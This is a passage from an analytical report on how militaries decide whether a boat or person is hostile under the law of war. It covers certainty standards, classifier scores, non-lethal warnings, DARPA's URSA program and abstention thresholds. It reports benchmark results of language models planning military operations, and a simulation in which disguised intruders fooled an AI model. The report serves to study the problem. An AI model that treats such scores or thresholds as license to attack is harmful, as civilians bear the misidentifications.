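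Human Rights Watch notes that rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war, so in wartime the captain's inference has to satisfy both. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which is what a captain infers when he concludes that they are attacking. Some states let him infer this on thin evidence. When the United Kingdom and France joined the Protocol, they declared that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Nasu and Watts quote the lawyer Bill Boothby, who thinks that a force guarding against surprise may be justified in attacking an object merely because of its "dubious character". Under that view, the presumption would do very little to protect a fisherman who is guarding his nets.

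Hostile intent and status as a fighter are easy to confuse as grounds for an attack. General McKenzie defended the attack on the van at Barisha by citing hostile intent, while the later review was about whether the men inside were civilians. Their status would not settle whether the van had been attacking or whether the troops had been wrong to feel threatened.

### How much doubt is too much?

Some states describe the required certainty in words, without giving a number. US troops in Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Schmitt and Schauss regard the American standards as policy, which can be stricter than the law.

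In the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, a UN tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, given the circumstances and the information available, that the person is a combatant. A court can apply this reasonableness test after an attack, but it gives a crew or a software designer little guidance beforehand. In 1988 the captains of the Vincennes and the Sides had much of the same evidence about Flight 655 and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was a threat.

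Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. He would discount the target's value by the chances that the identification is wrong, that the attack fails to destroy the target, and that destroying it brings no advantage. He would then weigh the discounted value against the harm to civilians if the attacker is mistaken. This has the same structure as the least-cost threshold, although Schmitt does not try to calculate one.

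The law professor Corn, in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, borrows graded standards from American law on police searches. Schmitt and Schauss summarize them:

| Target | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Enemy troops and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used by civilians | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | More likely than not |
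| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing |

Lawyers usually understand probable cause to require less than a 50% probability. Under Corn's scheme, an attacker could therefore need less evidence to target a fishing boat than to target the fishermen aboard, which makes little sense when the same missile would hit both.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that merely balancing the harms of possible mistakes would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. He therefore argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Beyond that minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm that mistakes would cause, but it must also reflect the view that killing is worse than letting die. Killing someone who poses no immediate threat generally requires conclusive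 reasons. Soldiers must either accept the risks needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire.

In the strait, the least-cost rule could permit firing at a boat that is 90% likely to be harmless. Haque's rule forbids this by setting a minimum probability that the boat is hostile. However, even if reasonable belief required only a probability above 50%, a crew following it with a d′ of 2 and no evidence beyond its sensors would stop just 10% of attackers when 1% of boats are hostile.

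Haque and Schmitt are closer than they first appear, because both require a minimum level of certainty before an attack. In 2016, Schmitt and two colleagues proposed that the presumption should hold whenever most of the evidence points to civilian status, or the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. Without a minimum, a sufficiently valuable target would justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian, and it is hard to see how the attacker would then be "considering" that person a civilian, as Article 50 requires. The article's wording therefore favors some minimum, though it doesn't specify a percentage.

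### Honest mistakes

In October 2015 an American aircraft fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. According to *Mistakes in War*, the US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. The military's investigators blamed human error and failures of process and equipment, and found that the aircrew did not know the building was a hospital. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* objects that the investigators cited no authority for treating "human errors" as different from a violation of the law of war.

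Under the Galić test, whether a mistaken attack breaks the rule depends on whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. An attacker who takes proper precautions and is still wrong has not broken the rule, while one who sincerely but carelessly misidentifies a hospital may have. Criminal guilt requires more. The Galić judges accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but not negligence. A state can therefore violate the law without any of its soldiers being guilty of a crime.

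Software complicates the question of doubt because an army can measure the software's error rate before using it. The Israeli army reportedly knew that about one in ten people flagged by its Lavender system was misidentified. A 90% probability would satisfy a more-likely-than-not standard for each person on the list, but probably not Haque's demand for conclusive reasons. A commander could defend each decision as reasonable but could not claim to be surprised by the total number of errors.

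### Can a classifier's score count as doubt?

The doubt that matters in law is that of the person who decides to attack, and that person must consider all the available information. A model's score is only one piece of that information, and it can be badly wrong. For example, the speed model's 92% probability that a 26-knot boat was an attacker was based on the assumption that half of all boats were attackers. Under a presumption of civilian status, the assumed share should be much lower.

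A correct score can also leave out information the commander needs. For example, a display reading "92%" does not show that the boat's crew may be protecting their nets. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that analysts should tell commanders what remains uncertain and what other explanations are possible.

Just Security criticizes a report on a suspected Islamic State site where surveillance had shown unarmed men opening a gate. The report treated this as consistent with a headquarters because fighters there would hide their weapons. But evidence that fits civilian and military use equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not help an attacker verify the target. A classifier could still count opening a gate as evidence of hostility if most of the gates in its training data belonged to headquarters.

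A threat score can create doubt more easily than remove it. A captain who fires at a boat that his system rates as probably harmless will have to explain why he disregarded the rating. He should also be less sure that the boat is hostile if the system warns that it is unlike anything in the training data, even if the threat score is high.

*The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* argues that military AI is changing the law, which has so far left commanders wide room for judgment. Armies might, for example, come to treat any threat score above an approved cut-off as proof that an attack was reasonable. That would make decisions more consistent, but whoever chose the cut-off would have resolved the doubt before anyone had seen the particular case.

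International negotiators have concentrated on human control. Government experts have been drafting a text on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a 2026 deadline. Their May 2025 draft calls for human judgment and control suited to the context, including limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. Such limits would reduce the variety of civilians a weapon encounters, but would not set the level of certainty required before it classifies one of them as an attacker.

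### Fishing boats and militia boats

Fishing boats have their own, much older protection. Hague Convention XI of 1907 exempts boats used exclusively for coastal fishing from capture until they take any part in hostilities. It also forbids states to use these boats for military purposes while they keep their peaceful appearance, which is almost exactly how a disguised militia operates.

The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of naval law by experts, is not binding, but it also exempts small coastal fishing boats from attack. A boat keeps this protection if it does its normal work, submits to identification and inspection, does not intentionally hamper warships, and stops or moves away when ordered. Under the manual, if there is doubt whether an exempt boat is contributing to military action, a navy must presume that it is not. Article 52(3) does not provide this presumption for these boats.

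Under the manual, a warship may attack a boat that breaks one of the conditions only if it cannot divert, capture or otherwise control the boat. The breach must also be serious enough that the boat has become, or may reasonably be assumed to be, a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate. A fisherman who fails to answer a radio order has broken a condition, but his silence alone would hardly meet this test.

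Many militia boats are neither small nor coastal. In a war, the large steel-hulled vessels around the Spratly Islands would probably count as enemy merchant ships. A navy may capture such ships but may attack them only if they become military objectives.

The legal status of the crews in China's maritime militia is unclear. If the militia is part of China's armed forces, an enemy at war with China may attack its members at any time, even while they are fishing. If it is a separate organized armed group, Schmitt and Schauss would allow attacks on any member, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow them only on those with a continuous combat function. If the crews are civilians, they lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC asks whether someone can be a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night, and the same question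 applies to a fisherman whom the authorities call up for a few weeks a year.

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) sets out three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. It must be designed to help one side against the other. A civilian lookout in an ambush meets all three conditions, so a crew that reports a warship's position for an imminent missile attack probably would too. Dobias thinks militia crews would become combatants if they helped to target ships or lay mines. Trawlers that block a strait are a harder case, because an enemy would have to establish that they were there to obstruct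 its ships rather than to fish.

*Shifting Warfare Paradigms* (Park and Thomas, 2023) proposes that the United States clarify and broaden its definition of a combatant at sea, and use anomaly detection to find civilian vessels that support military operations. Clarity would help crews on both sides. A broader definition is riskier, since one government cannot remove civilians' protection by relabeling them. An anomaly detector would mostly find unusual boats, which may not be supporting military operations.

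These questions of status arise only in armed conflict. In peacetime, belonging to the militia does not make a boat a lawful target, and a captain who fires on it must justify the shot by what the boat was doing.

### Testing language models on the law

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested whether language models respect the law of war when they plan operations. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to judge each plan. The compliance score is the share of opportunities to break a legal constraint in which the model complied. These are five of the nine results:

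| Model | Compliance | Legal constraints it identified | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 1.5% |

The last two are small enough to run on a laptop, which a unit in the field might need. Compressing Llama further, to run on weaker hardware, cut its compliance to 7.5%. Models that identified more of the constraints also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify the constraint. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

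The gap between the large and small models is too big to be a scoring error, but the differences among the top-scoring models may not mean much. The three judges, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 cases, they agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time.

The scores are also little evidence of how models judge ambiguous behavior. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites another 27%. In the published sample scenario, the briefing identifies the hospital, so the scenario only tests recall of the rule that hospitals are protected. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* has a similar limit. All three of its models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, but the simulation had already classified the targets.

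Li and colleagues created uncertainty by deleting or contradicting parts of the briefings, but for those trials they report only the tactical quality of the plans. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory. Models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. If they did this with reports about whether someone was a civilian, they would be ignoring the doubt that triggers Article 50. The published results don't show how often that happened.

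The tactical assessment may even discourage restraint. In the sample scenario, DeepSeek ordered its snipers to identify a hostile act before firing and not to shoot someone for "simply carrying a weapon". Li and colleagues criticize this as a "paralyzing" rule that would lead to friendly deaths. Their criticism is fair for known rebel fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully attack without waiting for a hostile act. But an armed man in a besieged city may also be a resident guarding his home, and DeepSeek's order is close to what the presumption requires in his case.

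## What reduces false alarms without missing more attacks?

A rule against firing when in doubt protects a fisherman only if the crew can resolve the doubt before an attacker could strike. Carl Gruenler, a program manager at a US naval air station, calls this problem the "Vincennes/Cole gap" in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Non-lethal weapons give soldiers more options to fight terrorism*. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner it should not have fired on, and the USS Cole did not fire on attackers when it should have. A higher threshold for firing might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Cole. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence or a way to make waiting less dangerous.

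### Warnings used as tests

A warning works as a test if harmless people and attackers respond to it differently. A ship can hail a boat by loudspeaker, shine a dazzling laser at it or fire a flash-bang, a device that emits a loud noise and bright light, and watch how the boat responds. RAND's *Revealing the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons* (2022) gives the usual inference that a driver who does not turn away probably means harm. The strength of this inference depends on how many harmless people also fail to turn away. If two thirds of them miss or misunderstand the warning, as in the earlier example, a driver's failure to turn away multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by only about 1.4.

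Enhanced non-lethal warnings may do much better. *Non-Lethal Weapons Concept Development & Experimentation*, a set of NATO slides by Nelson, cites "initial data" from a 2011 draft report that put their effectiveness at 80% to 90%. The slides do not define effectiveness. If it means the share of harmless people who turned away, and if 90% of attackers would keep coming, then the odds that a boat is hostile rise by a factor of 4.5 to 9 when it ignores the warning. A boat that was 2% likely to be hostile would then be 8% to 15% likely to be. This is still far from proof, so the larger benefit comes from the boats that turn away, which would remove 80% to 90% of the false alarms. Some attackers may turn away too, but they will not have attacked yet.

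Nelson also reports that NATO troops in Afghanistan gave no enhanced warning in most of the incidents where they escalated force and harmed civilians. Peaceful encounters may have lacked these warnings just as often, since the slides also mention a shortage of non-lethal equipment. The finding would be strong evidence for enhanced warnings if most peaceful encounters had included one.

The evidence had not improved much a decade later. In *How to Effectively Assess the Impact of Non-Lethal Weapons*, Romita Grocholski, Savitz and colleagues (2022) recommend using data sets on the weapons' impact "once those become available". In one US Navy trial, uncrewed boats carried a hailer, a laser and flash-bangs to deal with intruding vessels. According to Naval Technology, the Navy collected the boats' positions, surveys of fleet users and experts' notes. These data don't show whether a fisherman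 would have understood the signals.

Simulations have a similar limit. *Effectiveness of Non-Lethal Capabilities in a Maritime Environment* (Sickinger, 2006) simulates a warship returning to Norfolk, Virginia, past attackers, neutral traffic and loitering fishing boats, some of them suspicious. Including the fishing boats makes this a better test than most. But the simulation takes the boats' susceptibility to warnings as an input, so a navy can use the results to help choose ranges and tactics but not to learn how real crews react.

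The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a scheme with three zones around a ship. The ship's crew warns any craft that enters the outer zone, uses stronger non-lethal signals in the middle zone, and can assume that a craft in the inner zone is hostile. That assumption depends on the middle-zone signals, which the scheme requires to be so intense that any innocent crew would recognize the danger. The zones also move with the ship, so a ship in a narrow strait can bring all three zones over a boat anchored over its nets.

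Some devices reduce the harm of a mistake but don't help determine intent. A retired admiral interviewed by Defense Media Network lists reversible action, taken before anyone knows what a craft is, as a separate use of non-lethal weapons. Stopping a fisherman's engine is still a false alarm, but it is unlikely to kill him.

### What came of URSA

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the most ambitious attempt to use reactions as evidence. Its *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes a program, URSA, in which drones and ground sensors would pick out hostile people in a city before troops met them. Humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate.

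Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) relays DARPA's example of how URSA would work. A sensor near an overseas base detects someone walking toward the base away from the usual footpaths. A drone plays a warning, and the person runs into a building. URSA detects someone leaving by a door at the other end and confirms it is the same person. A second drone drops a flash-bang at a safe distance and plays a sterner warning. A third flies in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot. The person keeps the same gait and direction, and URSA sends a summary to a human supervisor.

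A harmless person could do all of this. Many people would run indoors if a drone shouted at them, and someone whose home or job is beyond the building would come out the other side. The example also depends on the software recognizing the person at the second door. If it mistakes someone else for that person, it will record them as having ignored a warning they never heard.

In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Army Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, then acting deputy director of the DARPA office behind the program, says that people might not hear a drone's message because they are deaf or the street is noisy. He says a second attempt should therefore use a different method, perhaps a laser on the ground. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless people cannot hear a loudspeaker, and each of the others ignores any given warning 20% of the time.

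| Warnings | Harmless people who ignore all three (of 1,000) | Effect on the odds of hostility, if attackers ignore each warning 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three by loudspeaker | 58 | Multiplied by 13 |
| Two by loudspeaker, then a laser that 80% of people heed, hearing or not | 18 | Multiplied by 41 |

Changing the warning method helps more than repeating the same warning, because most of the 58 people heard none of the three warnings. Root told FCW that once bystanders had had every chance to leave, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent," but moments later he said that people who stayed outside might have a very good reason. His second statement is better supported, because if one person in 1,000 is an attacker, someone who ignored even the better set of warnings is only 4% likely to be hostile.

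The test can also provoke the behavior it is meant to detect. Root noted that innocent suspects are often the angriest under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He admitted that the program might make things worse, and said of the idea, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work."

DARPA hired four companies for the first phase, for a combined $22.6 million, and planned to keep about two. According to Kitware, a software company on the team that continued, DARPA kept one team. Field tests were to run until spring 2022. The last public record of the program may be a demonstration to US military police leaders on April 12, 2023. Bennett (2023), a colonel who attended, reports that the leaders were "highly impressed" and were discussing further tests in training exercises. Neither he nor DARPA gives an accuracy figure, so nobody outside the program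 can tell whether people's reactions distinguished hostile people from bystanders.

In an October 2020 call for proposals, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA justified tests by saying that threats in cities are too rare for AI tools to identify accurately by watching alone. The new program, NEED, sought gentler tests that would not raise tensions. Route Fifty (2020) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that blocks a loiterer's view of a base. Someone spying on the base might move to see it again, while someone waiting for a bus would stay seated. This is plausible, but someone waiting for a bus may also get up if the vehicle blocks their view of the road.

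A related DARPA program applied the idea to whole campaigns of hostile acts short of war. I-Connect007's *Making Gray-Zone Activity More Black and White* describes software called COMPASS, meant to find the stimuli that reveal the most about an adversary's intentions. A state can evade such tests more easily than a lone bomber can, because it can study them and order its militia boats to respond as fishermen would.

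### Letting the software abstain

Software can abstain by labeling a case "unknown" and referring it to an operator. The simplest version uses two thresholds and refers every boat that scores between them. Suppose the system in the strait, with a d′ of 2, screens 1,000 boats, ten of which are attackers. It labels a boat hostile if it scores above 3, and an operator needs two minutes for each referral.

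| Score below which it calls boats harmless | Boats referred | Attackers among them | Attackers called harmless | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 502 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 17 hours |
| 0.5 | 312 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 163 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5 hours |

In every row, the software classifies only about three boats as hostile on its own, and one or two of those are harmless. A single threshold at 1 would have produced about 158 false alarms. But most of the improvement comes from referring the difficult boats to the operator, and in the middle row one in 40 of those boats is an attacker. Unless the operator has evidence that the software lacks, he can do little except apply a different threshold.

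Abstention also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as the speed model's mistake about the fisherman, and checks for unfamiliar cases often miss those that look like familiar ones. A developer can make abstention look better than it is by reporting accuracy only for the cases the software answered, which are the easy ones.

A second look can reverse a decision when there is time for one. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant tells an operator that a hostile convoy has crossed a set of coordinates and is now a valid target. A drone still gathering data then reports wounded soldiers, whom the law protects if they are no longer fighting.

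In many encounters, an operator has no time to review a case the system has labeled "unknown". A fast boat can reach the ship in the two minutes the operator needs. Root describes a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour, which leaves soldiers 15 seconds between seeing it and a possible explosion. When time runs out, the weapon either fires or does not, so a default must treat "unknown" as "hostile" or "harmless", and choosing that default sets a threshold. A test of a system that can answer "unknown" should therefore count its errors with the default applied, including errors in cases that no operator reached in time.

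### Independent sensors and local knowledge

A second sensor helps most when its errors have nothing to do with the first one's. For two equally good sensors whose errors have a correlation of r, the best combination has a sensitivity of:

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

| Sensors, each with a d′ of 2 | Combined d′ | False alarms and misses, threshold midway |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2.0 | 16% |
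| Two, correlation 0.9 | 2.1 | 15% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Two, unrelated errors | 2.8 | 8% |

Two cameras looking through the same haze may belong in the second row. A radar and a camera would usually do better, because haze that obscures the camera's view hardly affects the radar. When harmless behavior resembles an attack, though, the second sensor must also measure something different from the first. Another radar would only confirm that the fisherman is approaching fast, which was already known.

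The trials of friend-or-foe aids are the best evidence for any of the five measures, although those aids cannot recognize fishermen.

Local knowledge works by correcting the likelihood ratios. Suppose 90% of attackers come close to a ship. If only 3% of harmless boats do so in open water, a close approach multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. On a tuna ground in season, perhaps 45% of harmless boats come close, so the same approach only doubles the odds. With one attacker per 1,000 boats, the probability of an attack after a close approach is about 3% in open water and 0.2% on the tuna ground. On land, wedding guests in some countries fire rifles into the air, so gunfire near a wedding is much weaker evidence of an attack than gunfire on an ordinary night.

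This knowledge goes out of date and must be put in a form that software can use. A festival on the Islamic calendar comes about 11 days earlier each year, so last year's recordings would put it in the wrong week. A ship that passes through a strait once may have nobody aboard who knows the local calendar. Attackers know it well, and if a navy always ignores skiffs in tuna season, they can approach in skiffs then without being treated as a threat.

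A one-sentence warning can make a model harder to fool with a known trick. In the simulation by Ullah and colleagues, intruders disguised as birds fooled the near-frontier model in about 60% of decisions without a warning and in 0% to 25% with one. The warning made the model better at telling intruders from birds only if it still left real birds alone. A model that simply lowered its threshold and became more suspicious of anything that looked like a bird would also have caught more intruders.

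### Tests on harmless lookalikes

Most test data contain whatever traffic happened to pass, so rare activities hardly affect the score. A test set of harmless lookalikes deliberately includes fishing crews driving ships away from their nets, skiffs following a wake, smugglers, and racing boats. The invented results below show why the developer should report each activity separately.

| Activity | Boats tested | False alarms | Rate |
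|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the strait | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Following ships for tuna | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Protecting nets | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |

A navy that saw only the 4.5% might accept the system, then deploy it off a coast where most boats have nets in the water. Rates by place also matter because a boat protecting its nets may behave differently off Yemen than off Vietnam.

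Measuring a separate false-alarm rate for each activity in each place requires many more trials. After 20 boats without a false alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, testers need about 300 boats in a row without a false alarm. Repeating this for ten activities in five places would take about 15,000 trials. A navy could record much of this traffic cheaply, but few people will volunteer to speed toward a warship. Sailors playing fishermen are a poor substitute because they already know what the warnings mean.

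The test must also include attackers so that it measures misses. In the URSA test environment, DARPA measured how much a whole system changed accuracy compared with an unaided person who only watched. According to Intelligence Community News, it used sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here means the hit rate, not d′, and specificity is the share of harmless people whom the system correctly leaves alone. Comparing the system with a person is useful because a false-alarm rate of 5% is an improvement if soldiers on the same street have a rate of 20%.

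Testing reduces false alarms only if someone acts on the results. If the recordings show a difference between attackers and fishing boats guarding their nets, such as a turn back toward the nets, training on them can improve the software's ability to tell the two apart. If the tracks are the same, training can only make the software treat that track as less threatening, which also makes it more likely to miss attackers who copy it. Tests should therefore include some attackers that imitate the fishing boats.

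The experiments with marked practice targets support collecting data deliberately. So do those with an image detector that had already been given examples from some of the unfamiliar classes. Neither set of experiments used fishing boats.

### Distance, armor and uncrewed boats

The last measure is to reduce the harm from a mistake by adding distance or protection. A boat at 30 knots crosses the US Navy's 100-meter standoff distance in about six seconds. It needs more than four minutes to cover four kilometers, which is enough time for several warnings and a look through a camera. Armoring vessels or using uncrewed ones reduces the deaths from a missed attack. If warning is not an option, and a missed attack would kill ten people while a false alarm would kill one, firing minimizes expected deaths only when the probability of an attack is above 9%. If distance or armor cuts the deaths from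 a missed attack to one, that threshold rises to 50%.

With a d′ of 2 and 1% of boats hostile, that change cuts the share of harmless boats the crew fires on from 1.6% to 0.05%, but it also cuts the share of attackers the crew stops from 44% to 10%. The navy accepts more missed attacks because each one does less damage. Stationing an uncrewed boat ahead of the ship makes the tradeoff less severe, because an attacker who destroys it reveals himself before he reaches anyone. It also gives the crew time to collect better evidence.

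However, a government may treat the loss of a machine as an attack. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, hypothesizes that uncrewed vessels used in hostile acts short of war will strain maritime law and may contribute to unpredictable escalation, though she stresses that this outcome is not certain. If the loss of an empty boat had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war that killed 10,000 people, a miss would again mean ten expected deaths, and the threshold would fall back to 9%.

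In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region, and the United States prepared to bomb Iranian targets in response. President Trump said he called off the strikes because they might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Losing the drone almost led to a battle, but the strikes were easier to call off because no Americans had died.

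Ang (2019), an officer in Singapore's navy, is more optimistic in *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies*. Ang argues that fear of escalation keeps states from responding to disguised aggression, and that new technologies could shift the burden of escalation back to the aggressor. An uncrewed boat in front of a line of trawlers could do this, because the trawler crews would have to ram it or let it pass, and no sailor would have to decide whether to shoot first.

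The objection about riskier deployments is harder to answer. At the lower of the two false-alarm rates above, a navy would have to meet about 30 times as many harmless boats to fire on as many as before. A few crewed ships could not meet that many, but a large fleet of cheap uncrewed boats on permanent patrol in fishing grounds might. Baker expects uncrewed vessels to multiply because they cost less and put fewer people at risk. Fishermen may also approach an empty boat out of curiosity or to salvage it, which no crewed warship has to expect.

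Uncrewed boats also depend on their radio links. In the main experiment by Ullah and colleagues, teams directed by a single commander let an intruder through about 18 percentage points more often when radio range was short, although the estimate is very uncertain. Teams whose members divided assignments among themselves were less affected. A navy could copy that design, but more of the judgment about who is hostile would then happen on the boats, away from any human.

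### Which measures have the best evidence?

| Measure, strongest evidence first | Best evidence that it helps | Sensitivity or threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors and local knowledge | Trials in which friend-or-foe aids cut shootings of friends; none with civilians | Raises sensitivity |
| Tests on harmless lookalikes | Controlled experiments with practice targets and photographs | Neither by itself; retraining can raise sensitivity or only move the threshold |
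| Warnings used as tests | Early field figures with no clear definition; no published accuracy for URSA | Raises sensitivity if harmless people receive and understand the warning |
| Distance, armor and uncrewed platforms | Calculation, and naval trials without published error rates | Moves the threshold; the extra time can raise sensitivity |
| Abstention | Calculation, and photograph tests that most close resemblances passed | Splits one threshold into two; helps only if the next judge has better evidence |
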